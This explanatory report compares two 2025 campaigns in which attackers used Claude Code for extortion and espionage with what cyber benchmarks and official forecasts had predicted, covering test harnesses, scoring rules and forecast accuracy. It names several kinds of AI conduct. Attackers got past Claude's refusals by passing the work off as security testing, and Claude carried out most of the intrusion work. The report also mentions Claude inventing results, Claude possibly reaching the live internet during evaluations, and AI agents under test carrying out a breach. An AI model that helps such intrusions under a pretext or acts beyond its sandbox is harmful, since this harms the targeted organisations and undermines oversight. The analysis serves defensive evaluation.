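# AI-run hacking campaigns reported in 2025 compared with what cyber benchmarks predicted

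## The two campaigns and how AI hacking ability is tested

In August and November 2025 Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude language models, published accounts of two campaigns in which attackers used Claude Code, its programming assistant that can run commands on a user's computer, to hack other organisations. By then AI companies, academics and government institutes had spent about two years testing how well language models hack, mostly on puzzles and simulated networks, and official bodies had forecast how attackers would use them. The campaigns make it possible to compare those tests and forecasts with real attacks.

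### What Anthropic reported

The August case was data extortion, in which a thief copies an organisation's files and threatens to publish them. Anthropic attributed it to one cybercriminal, whom it labelled GTG-2002. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), the criminal used Claude Code to find vulnerable systems, collect passwords, get into networks, sort the stolen files and write the ransom demands, some of them above $500,000. The report describes the operation as "potentially affecting" at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025), describes the same 17 as targets. Neither description establishes how many organisations were broken into or lost data.

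Anthropic attributed the November espionage campaign, with high confidence, to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it calls GTG-1002. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that the group targeted roughly 30 entities, including technology corporations, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and that investigators confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. People picked the targets and approved the main steps, and Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In both campaigns, the attackers got past Claude's refusals by passing the work off as legitimate security testing.

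Anthropic reported in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) that the method used in the November 2025 campaign had spread to every class of attacker it had investigated, from state services to lone individuals.

### The stages of an intrusion

Security specialists divide an attack into stages, and the number varies. Highland Council's *What you can do to combat cyber attacks*, a leaflet for organisations, lists four: survey, delivery, breach and affect. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour, had 14 categories in 2025, which it calls tactics. It has had 15 since April 2026, when its maintainers split one in two, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). Five stages are enough to follow the two campaigns.

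The attacker starts with reconnaissance, working out which machines an organisation exposes to the internet, what software they run and where they look weak. Entry means getting onto one of those machines with a stolen or guessed password or through a vulnerability, which is a flaw in the software or its setup. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a vulnerability. Some vulnerabilities, called zero-days, have no fix yet. Others have a fix that the system's owner has not installed.

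The first machine an attacker breaks into seldom holds what they want, so they next move through the network. They look for more passwords, try them on neighbouring machines, and work up to an account with administrator powers. They then copy out databases, mail and documents, which is called exfiltration.

Attackers use stolen data differently depending on their motive. A spy sorts it by intelligence value, while an extortionist reads the victim's financial records to judge how much to ask for, then writes the demand. Most tests of hacking ability leave out this last stage, which is mostly reading and writing, the ordinary work of a language model.

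### Agents and the software around them

An AI agent is a language model that runs tools and acts on the results over many steps, whereas a chatbot answers questions and leaves a person to act on the answers. Surrounding software gives the model a goal and a list of tools it may call. The model writes a command, the software runs it and returns the output, and the model writes the next command. This loop continues until the task is finished, the budget runs out or a person steps in. In the announcement that accompanied its November report, Anthropic described agents as systems that chain tasks together with "only minimal, occasional human input".

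Claude Code is an agent built for programmers. It can search and edit files, run tests and use command-line programs. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* presented it as a collaborator that keeps the user in the loop at every step. Its uses aren't limited to programming, because it can run a network scanner the same way it runs a test. In the espionage case, by Anthropic's account, people stepped in at perhaps four to six critical decision points per hacking campaign.

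Evaluators build the software, called a test harness, that surrounds a model during a test. It sets which tools the model may use, how much time and how many attempts it gets, and how much text it may read and write, counted in tokens (fragments of words). Attackers build similar software, called an attack framework, which splits up the work, keeps records and runs tools.

The harness can change a score a great deal. Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reproduced 28.9 percent of the known flaws in a test called CyberGym when it could spend no more than $2 per flaw. With thirty tries and no such cap, at about $45 per task, the figure was 66.7 percent. Neither figure is the model's true ability, but the second is closer to what a motivated attacker would get. Larger budgets also help stronger models. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute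 (AISI) gave models up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and the best of them were still improving at the limit.

### Three kinds of test

The smallest unit of testing is the capture-the-flag challenge, or CTF, a self-contained hacking puzzle. The player attacks a deliberately vulnerable program or machine, or breaks a code, to recover a secret string called the flag. In Jeopardy-style CTFs, players work through separate puzzles sorted by topic, while in attack-and-defence CTFs, teams protect their own machines and attack other teams'. *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security* (2025), a review of the field, rates the Jeopardy style as easier to score and less realistic.

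A CTF is simple to score because the player either finds the flag or does not, but the format also removes difficulties that real attackers face. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) notes that the target is already chosen, a flaw certainly exists, and nobody is defending. *Cybersecurity AI in OT* (2025), an account of an AI system's run in a competition on industrial control systems, adds that the puzzles stay fixed while real opponents adapt, and that wrong answers carry no penalty. However, the 2025 review cites studies in which people used techniques from CTFs in professional penetration tests, the authorised break-ins that companies pay for. Those studies concern human learners, so they do not establish whether the same holds for language models.

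A benchmark collects many such challenges and reports the share a model solves, so evaluators can compare models and follow them over time. Through 2025, Anthropic tracked Cybench, a set of 40 challenges taken from CTF competitions. *Cybench* (2024) acknowledges that competition organisers design the tasks for a short time span, that a typical task has a few files of tens to hundreds of lines, and that no task comes from a live system, although some contain vulnerabilities catalogued in real products.

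A high solve rate can also overstate a model's hacking ability. Solutions to old competition puzzles circulate online, so a model may have seen them in training. Models also recover some flags through shortcuts. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) traced the steps by which six models recovered flags and found that, for the median model, only 62 percent of recoveries on Cybench were genuine. Only 42 percent of the shortcut recoveries included an exploitation stage, compared with 89 percent of the genuine ones.

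Cyber ranges test more than single puzzles do because they simulate a network of several machines on which a whole attack can take place. AISI was building its own ranges before either campaign came to light. In a February 2025 talk, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explained that this was because public CTFs were too simple, too unrealistic and poor at representing defensive monitoring. One of AISI's ranges, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network and divides the attack into 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them. Evaluators count the steps completed, so they can also see how far a failed attempt got.

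Ranges also have gaps. The test starts with the attacker already inside the network, so it does not measure entry from outside. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, noted that the institute's ranges have no active defenders or defensive tools, and that models are not penalized for actions that would set off alarms. These gaps matter more now than they did in 2025. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, became the first to finish "The Last Ones" that April, in 3 of 10 attempts, and Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported in May that it had since completed AISI's other range too. AISI still would not say whether the model could attack a well-defended system.

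### Two kinds of evidence

Anyone reading a benchmark result can find out what the model faced, how often it tried and how often it failed. A machine checks the answer, and another laboratory can run the same tasks. What the result lacks is a victim: no administrator notices the intruder, and no stolen file has any value. (Even this has lately needed a caveat. Anthropic halted all its cyber evaluations on 23 July 2026 after finding transcripts in which Claude may have reached the live internet.)

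A company's disclosure, by contrast, describes real organisations and real harm, but readers outside the company see neither the records nor the failures. Anthropic named none of the organisations in either campaign. The ransom notes and work summaries in its August report are simulations written by its own staff, and only selected partners received the technical traces that might let others recognise the attacker. In November it acknowledged that it could see only the use of Claude, which leaves out whatever the attackers did by hand or with other products.

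The lack of information about failed attempts is the bigger obstacle to comparing the campaigns with tests. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of intrusions among roughly 30 targets, which suggests that most attempts failed, or at least that Anthropic could not confirm that they succeeded. The defences may have held, the agent may have got stuck, or Anthropic may have closed the accounts first, and each explanation would lead to a different judgement of the model's ability. The published cases also don't show how common such attacks are, because Anthropic can report only what it catches, and it wrote in its 2026 report that it selects the most notable and novel activity.

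### The order of events

The dates matter, because a forecast counts as a forecast only if it came before the forecaster knew the outcome.

- **24 February 2025.** Anthropic released the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet and, as a limited research preview, Claude Code. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, recorded the release on his blog that day.
- **7 May.** The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published its forecast of AI-assisted attacks up to 2027.
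- **22 May.** Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and opened Claude Code to general use, as it announced in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4* (2025).
- **June.** Anthropic identified the data-extortion activity, by the date it gave later, in its November report.
- **27 August.** Anthropic published the data-extortion case. This date and that of the November report are also in Malpedia, a catalogue of malware and threat reports.
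- **Mid-September.** Anthropic detected the espionage campaign and spent the next ten days mapping it and banning accounts.
- **3 October.** Anthropic argued in *Building AI for cyber defenders* that AI's effect on cybersecurity had reached an inflection point.
- **13 November.** Anthropic published the espionage case. The next day it corrected the announcement, which had put the attack's speed at thousands of requests per second; the new text read "thousands of requests, often multiple per second".

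About two months or more passed between detection and publication in each case. The June date does not fit neatly with the August report, which gives no detection date and refers to 17 organisations "in just the last month". That month presumably ended at the discovery, not at publication, but Anthropic did not say so.

Neither account names the model running inside Claude Code. The product offered several models over the period, which makes it hard to match the campaigns with test scores. A reader can at best list the models on sale at the time.

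The October post cannot count as a prediction of the espionage campaign reported in November, because Anthropic had known of the campaign for over two weeks by 3 October. In November, Anthropic recalled the post's inflection-point argument and wrote that it had predicted these capabilities would continue to evolve. The post cites the extortion case and mentions espionage only in general terms.

The NCSC's forecast came early enough to compare with the campaigns, and one part of it is unusually testable. In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, the NCSC judged "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" unlikely in that period and expected skilled attackers to stay in the loop. "Unlikely" comes from a fixed scale of probability terms. An advanced attack that ran from start to finish without human direction would count against that judgement. The NCSC also judged that AI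 will almost certainly make elements of intrusion more effective and efficient, which almost any campaign would support.

Benchmark scores raise a different problem, because the share of 40 puzzles that a model solves predicts nothing about attacks on hospitals or ministries until someone states which real task the score represents and how much human help the attacker may have. So the first question is which tests and forecasts were specific enough for these two campaigns to confirm or contradict.

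## What developers' tests found before release

Anthropic made the most specific public statements about what its models could do for a hacker. It tested each new model's hacking ability before release and published the results in a system card, a developer's report on a model's safety tests. The 2025 cards cover the main models that attackers could have run inside Claude Code during the two campaigns.

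### What Anthropic's policy required

Anthropic tests its models under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties more capable models to stricter tiers of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels. For weapons of mass destruction and automated AI research, the policy defines capability thresholds, and a model that crosses one needs a higher tier. The policy also required tests for hacking, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, published in May, states that the company had no formal cyber threshold at any level and believed that the subject "requires ongoing assessment". So no score on a hacking test could by itself have obliged Anthropic to add safeguards. Opus 4 did ship with third-tier safeguards, though Anthropic added them because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

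Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, from November, explains the missing threshold. The policy covers catastrophes that cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage or thousands of deaths in a single incident, and Anthropic was unsure that a cyberattack could reach that scale. The extortion case was far smaller, and would have totalled $8.5 million if all 17 organisations had each paid $500,000.

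Anthropic described the attackers it worried about instead of setting a threshold. Unsophisticated criminals might copy known, very damaging attacks, or carry out many more small attacks, which were limited mainly by the difficulty of automating them. States with few resources might come to operate like the best state hacking groups. Anthropic thought this was most likely once models could find new vulnerabilities and write exploits at expert level.

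The extortion case resembles the small criminal attacks on this list, but the espionage case resembles them less. According to Anthropic's November account, the espionage operation relied overwhelmingly on open-source security tools, so Claude helped the group without doing the expert-level exploit work that Anthropic had been watching for.

### The May 2025 results

Each model worked on a Linux machine with standard security tools, and Anthropic counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 30 tries. Anthropic rated difficulty with a scoring system that roughly estimates how long a human would need, which is under an hour and a half for an easy challenge, up to four hours for a medium one and far longer for a hard one. The company checked for refusals and found none that lowered the scores.

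| Type of challenge | What the model had to do | Challenges | Opus 4 solved | Sonnet 4 solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | Find and use a flaw in a web application | 15 | 12 | 11 |
| Cryptography | Break a flawed encryption scheme | 22 | 8 | 7 |
| Binary exploitation | Take control of a vulnerable program on a remote server | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| Reverse engineering | Work out what a compiled program does and where it is weak | 8 | 4 | 3 |

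Four more challenges involved several connected machines, which the model had to map and then break into. Opus 4 solved two of them, the easy one and one of three medium ones. Sonnet 4 solved only the easy one. Anthropic considered these challenges the closest to real operations and wrote that any success on them was significant. It also reported that a Claude model had solved a network challenge without assistance for the first time. On three larger simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines, Opus 4 did better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the help of specialised attack software, but the card gives no scores. Anthropic did not run Sonnet 4 on these networks.

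The models' results varied more with the difficulty of the challenges than with their type. Opus 4 solved 23 of 29 easy challenges, 5 of 15 medium ones and 3 of 14 hard ones. Sonnet 4 solved 21 easy, 2 medium and 2 hard ones. With thirty tries at each challenge, both models usually succeeded at least once on those that take a person up to an hour and a half, but rarely on longer ones.

Anthropic concluded that the models "do not demonstrate catastrophically risky capabilities in the cyber domain". Neither campaign contradicts that, because neither was a catastrophe as the policy defines one. Anthropic repeated the conclusion almost word for word for Opus 4.5 in its November card, which mentions both campaigns. Since the conclusion barely changed after the attacks, it cannot have been much use for predicting them.

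The detailed results were more informative than the verdict. Anthropic used the network challenges as its main indicator of catastrophic risk, and the web, cryptography and binary challenges to help assess lesser risks such as ransomware. It described web applications as the largest attack surface for large-scale cybercrime and argued that even a model with moderate success rates could help criminals there, especially novices who struggle to interpret a scanner's results. Opus 4 solved 12 of the 15 web challenges. Anthropic identified the extortion activity the next month.

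This is the May card's closest match to the extortion case, but it is still a loose one. The criminal also used Claude Code to sort stolen files and write ransom demands, and the suite tested neither.

### What the outside evaluator saw

Pattern Labs, a security company since renamed Irregular, built challenges with Anthropic and published its own account of the tests. *From Scripts to Strategy* reports that Opus 4 solved 31 of 48 challenges (65 percent) and Sonnet 4 solved 25 (52 percent).

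The card's five categories add up to the same 31 and 25 solved challenges, but they contain 58 challenges in total, ten more than Irregular counted. Using that total would lower the success rates to 53 and 43 percent. Irregular's 80 percent for web challenges matches the card's 12 out of 15, so the extra ten must be in the other categories. Neither document explains them. Anthropic also noted that its breakdown already included results from Cybench, so the breakdown and the Cybench score are not independent evidence.

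Irregular's descriptions of how the models worked are more useful than its totals. One challenge was a website with login tokens that were easy to guess. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost never solved it and tended to fixate on the last file it had opened. Sonnet 4 sometimes found the weakness by trying generic possibilities. Opus 4 found it by reading the site's source code. On a harder web challenge that required several steps in the right order, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded less than 1 percent of the time and Opus 4 succeeded well over 50 percent of the time.

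The failures were often mundane. Sonnet 4 once tried to save a script in a folder that did not exist. It found the problem and created the folder, but then dropped its original plan and tried something else. Another time, it scanned a network for a server but skipped about 150 addresses in the middle of the range. Both models usually picked a suitable tool and then misread its output or gave it the wrong settings. Anthropic's *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (July 2025) described the same tests as showing significant progress, but also trouble keeping to a long plan when something unexpected happened.

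A model that does not recover from one of these lapses fails the test, but in a real attack a person who checks in occasionally can notice that the agent has skipped half a network and tell it to go back. Irregular similarly wrote that long-term planning remained a challenge "without extensive scaffolding", meaning software around the model that keeps it on course. The espionage group had both the software and the people. Because the tests gave the model less help than the attackers did, these particular weaknesses were poor grounds for reassurance.

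### Why Cybench scores differ

Anthropic tested less when it released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025. Its policy asks for a full assessment only when a model is "notably more capable" than the last one assessed, and Opus 4.1 was not. According to Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025), the company ran some of its cyber tests, all automated, and had no experts try attacks with the model by hand. Opus 4.1 solved 18 of 35 Cybench tasks, and Opus 4 solved 16.

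That second number is odd, because Anthropic had reported in May that Opus 4 solved 22 of 39 Cybench tasks. (Sonnet 4 also solved 22, so Cybench did not distinguish the two models, although the wider suite did.) At most five of the 39 tasks can be missing from the later set of 35, so Opus 4 should still have solved at least 17. The drop must have another cause, perhaps a different setup or just luck.

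A single model's scores vary much more than this between publishers. TakeOverBench's *Cyber-offense*, a page that tracks dangerous AI abilities, copies its figures from the official Cybench leaderboard. These are what Cybench calls "unguided" scores, the success rate when nobody breaks the task into smaller steps for the model. Princeton University's HAL leaderboard ran the benchmark separately. Anthropic published several figures of its own, including one for ten tries in its October post, *Building AI for cyber defenders*.

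| Model | Source | Counting rule | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | TakeOverBench | Official leaderboard, unguided | 20% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Princeton HAL | Share of 40 tasks solved | 17.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | TakeOverBench | Official leaderboard, unguided | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic, August 2025 | At least once in 30 tries, 35 tasks | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic, May 2025 | At least once in 30 tries, 39 tasks | 56% |
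| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | TakeOverBench | Official leaderboard, unguided | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic, November 2025 | Average over single tries | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic, October 2025 | At least once in 10 tries | 76.5% |

The number of tries explains most of the spread. A model with a 5 percent chance of solving a task on one attempt has about a 79 percent chance (1 − 0.95³⁰) of solving it at least once in thirty. Sonnet 4.5 passed 80 percent of 37 tasks when given 30 tries at each. The generous rule better fits an attacker who can try thirty organisations or retry quietly, while the strict rule better fits one who has a single chance before an alarm sounds.

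The tasks also vary, because Anthropic left out between one and five of the 40 puzzles in different cards, citing technical reasons when it gave any. The software and the budget around the model vary too. Some score differences are trivial, such as the one-puzzle difference between the two scores for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

By the spring of 2026, Cybench no longer separated strong models. When it was published in August 2024, the best model solved 17.5 percent of the tasks unguided, and *Cybench* reports that no model solved, without guidance, a task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes. Third-party notes, also titled *Cybench*, on Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview give both that model and Claude Opus 4.6 a perfect single-try score on the 35 tasks Anthropic runs. AI World's *Cybench, a yardstick AI outgrew* (2026) gives Opus 4.6 about 100 percent only with 30 tries.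 The two sources agree on Mythos Preview, so the benchmark was saturated by April 2026 at the latest. During the campaigns, the best scores were still well below 100 percent.

### Which model the attackers used

Anthropic did not name the model in either of its two disclosures or in the cyber section of the Opus 4.5 card, which describes both campaigns again.

Release dates narrow down which Claude models the attackers could have used. If Anthropic found the extortion activity in June 2025, the main candidates are Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, because Opus 4.1 came out on 5 August. Opus 4.1 is also a candidate for the espionage campaign, which Anthropic detected in mid-September. Sonnet 4.5 almost certainly wasn't used, because it came out on 29 September, after Anthropic had spent about ten days banning the accounts. The attackers may also have switched between models.

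Not knowing which model was used matters most for the extortion case. If the criminal used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Irregular found almost never solved a fairly simple web challenge, the campaign would suggest that puzzle-solving skill has little to do with successful extortion. If it was Opus 4, which had just done well on web challenges, the tests would look like a reasonable guide to how much a model can help with real intrusions. The published evidence is consistent with either model, so it is impossible to tell from the campaigns whether models with higher scores do more damage.

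None of these candidate models scored above 38 percent on the official Cybench leaderboard, as TakeOverBench reproduces it. Whichever one the attackers used, it failed most of the puzzles on that leaderboard, yet they broke into real organisations with it. A low or middling score therefore did not mean that a model was useless to an attacker.

### The Sonnet 4.5 statement

Anthropic made its clearest statement on autonomy when it released Claude Sonnet 4.5, about two weeks after it detected the espionage campaign. The model's *System Card* (2025) reports that feedback from red-teamers, specialists who test a system by attempting attacks with it, suggested the model was "unable to conduct mostly-autonomous or advanced cyber operations". A little over six weeks later, Anthropic published the espionage case and estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work.

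The red-teamers assessed Sonnet 4.5, a newer model than the attackers had, so any limit they found should have applied at least as strongly to its weaker predecessors. Anthropic knew of the campaign by the time it published the model's system card, but the card's conclusions on cyber risk do not mention it.

Test results supported the red-teamers. Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than any earlier Claude model on 23 private challenges made with Irregular, but it solved almost none of the expert-level ones. Anthropic also tested whether its models could reach at least one critical asset, such as valuable data, on simulated networks within five attempts. At least one model succeeded in four environments, but none, including Sonnet 4.5, succeeded in five others. Anthropic took this as evidence of a "critical gap" in the ability to run mostly autonomous operations from start to finish. For these runs,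 it had removed the specialised attack software and left the model with a plain command line.

The claim about advanced operations is compatible with the campaign, because Anthropic described the group as using widely available tools and little custom malware. A model can fail every expert-level puzzle and still run a scanner, read the output and try a stolen password on the next machine.

"Mostly autonomous" is harder to reconcile with what happened. If it means the share of the work that the model does, then 80 to 90 percent is most of it, and the red-teamers were wrong about what attackers could already do. But Anthropic applied the phrase to whole operations in which nobody steps in. On this reading there is no contradiction, because people chose promising targets and decided when the agent should go further in the espionage campaign, while nobody did either in Anthropic's simulated networks.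 The small share of targets where Anthropic confirmed an intrusion also looks like what a model with a critical gap would produce.

The second reading is closer to what Anthropic tested, but the statement was still a bad guide to the danger, for reasons given in the same card. Anthropic wrote that a model might strengthen skilled state groups while producing a smaller part of the attack. By that reasoning, a model that can't run an operation alone could still be useful to a government's hackers. Anthropic also suspected that looser limits, better software around the model and repeated tries would bring out ability that existing tests missed.

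Irregular's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 Cybersecurity Capabilities Evaluation* judged that the model would give only "limited help to a moderately skilled cyberoffensive operator", because it could not solve most hard challenges. This reasoning is incomplete, because hard challenges test whether a model can do something the operator can't, but not how much time it saves on things the operator can do but would have to repeat across thirty organisations. If Anthropic's account of the espionage campaign is roughly right, the group gained mostly in speed and volume, which the challenges did not measure. Irregular's judgement may still hold for a lone operator of middling skill, rather than a state-backed team with its own attack framework.

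People noticed the tension with the pre-release tests as soon as Anthropic disclosed the campaign. On an AI safety forum, *baybar's Shortform* quoted the red-teamers' sentence and said the card would have suggested such an attack was not yet possible. Baybar concluded that people learn much about a model only after its release.

One reply granted that the sentence was probably true but argued that the gap between language models and the best human hackers provides very little safety, because attackers do not need advanced operations when simple ones succeed. Standard security tools are easy to run after a little practice, and many organisations leave weaknesses that those tools will find. The writer thought convincing fraudulent emails, which need no hacking skill, were probably a greater threat than competent scanning.

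The May results fit this argument, since Opus 4 solved about four-fifths of the easy challenges and the attackers mostly used easy techniques. The argument also explains why the system cards were reassuring, as they gave most weight to the hardest tasks, where the models failed. But if the tools are so easy to learn, a state-backed group could have run them without Claude, and the attacks would show less about the model than about how poorly many organisations defend themselves. Choosing between those explanations would require measuring how many more organisations the group could attack with Claude than without it, which none of the pre-release tests in these cards did.

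## What official bodies and evaluators forecast

Some official bodies had used expert judgement to estimate how much more an attacker achieves with AI than without it (uplift). Others had forecast how much of their work attackers would be able to automate. These forecasts are about what attackers do, so the two campaigns are more direct evidence about them than about scores on benchmark puzzles. But several of the forecasts were so vague that no campaign could have contradicted them.

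### The NCSC's forecast to 2027

The NCSC drew on classified intelligence, industry and academic sources for its May 2025 assessment. Its most testable judgement was that fully automated, advanced attacks were unlikely in the period to 2027. Only an attack that was both fully automated and advanced would contradict it.

People directed both campaigns, so neither was fully automated. Anthropic called the espionage campaign the first documented large-scale cyberattack "executed without substantial human intervention", but said in the same announcement that Claude's invented results were an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Anthropic said humans were "very much still in the loop" in the extortion case.

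It is harder to say whether the espionage campaign was advanced, because the NCSC did not define "advanced". Anthropic called the operation highly sophisticated, but its full report described widely available tools and little custom malware. Either way, the forecast held in 2025 because the attack was not fully automated.

The NCSC's forecast that skilled attackers would stay "in the loop" was only a modest success, because the phrase covers both an operator who types every command and one who approves a handful of steps. The espionage campaign was news mostly because of that difference. The NCSC also expected skilled attackers to experiment with automating "elements" of an attack, such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, which suggests it expected AI to do a smaller share of the work than Anthropic reported six months later.

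The NCSC also thought it highly likely that AI would increase the volume and impact of intrusions by improving existing techniques, without creating new kinds of attack. Both campaigns fit this forecast, since scanning for weak systems and trying stolen passwords are old techniques. The NCSC was less accurate about who would use which models. It thought that only highly capable states would have the money, data and expertise to get the most out of AI, and that most other groups would use or adapt commercial and open-source models. But the state-sponsored group that Anthropic reported used a product that any programmer could buy.

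The NCSC's main forecast looks weaker by late 2026. *BlueSTAR* (2026), a paper on automated cyber defence, describes a breach that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed in July 2026. A system of AI agents, which were models under evaluation, carried out the breach in thousands of separate actions. That is very close to a fully automated, end-to-end attack, but the NCSC was writing about hostile states and criminals, and neither was directing these agents. *BlueSTAR* concludes that an intrusion of this kind no longer requires a skilled attacker. One incident among models under test does not establish that, because ordinary criminals may not have the same models or computing power.

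*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls, argues that autonomous intrusion into a weakly defended company network is no longer confined to a few closed models. Breaking into such a network may not require an "advanced" attack, so whether the NCSC's forecast holds until 2027 now depends mainly on what "advanced" means. Even a clear failure would not prove the forecast unreasonable, because "unlikely" left a real possibility open. The NCSC used a stronger term, "remote chance", elsewhere in the assessment.

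### The NCSC's 2024 forecast by stage of attack

The NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, from January 2024, covered the following two years, so both campaigns fall within its period. It graded the expected uplift for three classes of attacker at each stage of an attack. On its scale, "moderate uplift" ranks below "uplift".

| Stage | Highly capable states | Other capable states, firms selling to states, organised crime | Less-skilled criminals and activists |
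|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Moderate uplift | Moderate uplift | Uplift |
| Social engineering, phishing, passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant uplift, from a low base |
| Malware and exploits | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal uplift | Moderate uplift, from a low base |
| Moving through the network | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift | No uplift |
| Exfiltration | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

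The forecast in the last row was the most accurate. The NCSC reasoned that AI would help attackers find the most valuable files by summarising data quickly, and Claude sorted stolen data in both campaigns. Anthropic's pre-release tests did not cover this work, although the NCSC had pointed to it about a year and a half before the extortion case.

Of the forecasts in the NCSC's table, the one for moving through a network holds up worst. The NCSC rated AI's uplift at this stage "minimal" and expected the stage to keep relying on human expertise, but Anthropic reported that the espionage group's framework used Claude to harvest usernames and passwords and gain further access with them. Anthropic's account does not strictly refute the rating, because a skilled team could have done the same work by hand. Still, "minimal" is hard to square with a group that automated much of the stage.

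The NCSC also expected AI to help attackers mainly with social engineering (tricking people into giving up access). Anthropic's accounts of the two campaigns centre on scanning, passwords and software flaws instead. Two cases are weak evidence of where most attackers benefit, so the forecast is still neither confirmed nor refuted.

### Where Google DeepMind expected AI to save cost

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, published by Google DeepMind in March 2025, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues examined which stages of an attack take a lot of time, money or rare skill and might take much less with AI. They argue that the main danger of advanced AI in hacking is a sharp reduction in these requirements. They distinguish capability uplift, which lets more people attempt sophisticated attacks, from throughput uplift, which makes attacks faster and more numerous.

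To find the expensive stages, the team asked ten offensive security experts at Google about thirteen major attacks since 2010. For each stage, the experts estimated the working days and money that a typical Google specialist would need to repeat it without AI. The team converted the days into dollars at a salary of $500,000 and called any stage that made up at least 10 percent of the total cost a bottleneck.

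Preparing the attack tools was the largest cost, averaging about 36 percent of the total. Reconnaissance took 19 percent. The final stage, in which attackers steal or destroy what they came for, took about 18 percent, or 11 percent without one unusually expensive case.

The team then tested Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished challenges, and it solved 11. Its success rate was 40 percent on staying hidden and about 6 percent on exploiting vulnerabilities. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that AI at the time mainly helped attackers work faster and at larger scale and did not give them breakthrough abilities.

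This judgement describes the campaigns better than any other published before them. Anthropic reported that both attackers used known techniques at a pace and volume that would normally need a team. The test results give little support to the part of the conclusion about speed and scale, because the challenges measured neither. The researchers had also studied more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which are better evidence. In some of these, months before the extortion case, people asked a model to identify sensitive documents in large stores of data.

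The cost estimates match the reported activity less closely. The espionage group avoided much of the most expensive stage by using open-source tools, and Anthropic's account describes large savings in reconnaissance, the second most expensive. The thirteen attacks are also a poor guide to cheaper operations because the team chose them for their exceptional impact. The paper described the present and predicted that AI would change attackers' costs, but it gave no size or date for the change, so later events could hardly prove it wrong.

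### The International AI Safety Report before and after

The International AI Safety Report is a review of research on AI risks, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and advised by a panel with members from 30 countries. Its interim edition, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), found that models working on their own could complete only basic challenges and narrow tasks, such as hacking a highly insecure website.

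In October 2025, a month before Anthropic disclosed the espionage campaign, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, saw "significant weaknesses" in AI's ability to carry out full attack sequences without human guidance. They therefore considered people working with AI the main near-term threat. Their forecast matches what Anthropic disclosed, but it is not independent of the NCSC's May assessment, which they cited as one of three sources for the point.

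The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, took account of the campaign, noting at least one real incident in which people intervened only at critical decision points. It stated that nobody had reported a fully autonomous, end-to-end attack, and attributed this to models running irrelevant commands, losing track of where they are and failing to recover from simple errors. If *BlueSTAR*'s account of the Hugging Face breach is right, the report's statement that AI systems "cannot yet execute [such attacks] autonomously" was out of date within five months.

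In May 2025 the NCSC judged that AI would almost certainly lead to more frequent and more intense cyber threats. This is one of its most confident forecasts, but it is nearly impossible to score because attacks can increase for reasons other than AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* quotes industry figures that fit the forecast, including a 92.7 percent rise in the volume of data stolen by ten major ransomware families. But it judges that AI's contribution to the growth in data theft was limited and probably secondary to other causes, and warns that better detection can also raise the number of recorded attacks. The NCSC's remark that "technical surprise is likely" is even vaguer and would fit almost any outcome.

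### Anthropic's claim that capability had doubled

When Anthropic disclosed the espionage campaign, it wrote that its evaluations had shown "cyber capabilities doubling in six months". The measurement came from its October post, *Building AI for cyber defenders*, which compared two models on 37 of the 40 Cybench puzzles, with ten attempts at each. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, solved 35.9 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released at the end of September, solved 76.5 percent. The later score is 2.13 times the earlier one, which over about seven months gives a doubling time of roughly six and a half months.

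The October figure was a success rate on one benchmark under one counting rule, and by November Anthropic was describing it as a doubling of capabilities in general. Doublings are a poor way to measure a success rate because it cannot exceed 100 percent, so a rate of 76.5 percent cannot double again. The change also looks larger when expressed as the odds of solving a puzzle (successes divided by failures), which rose nearly sixfold over the same period.

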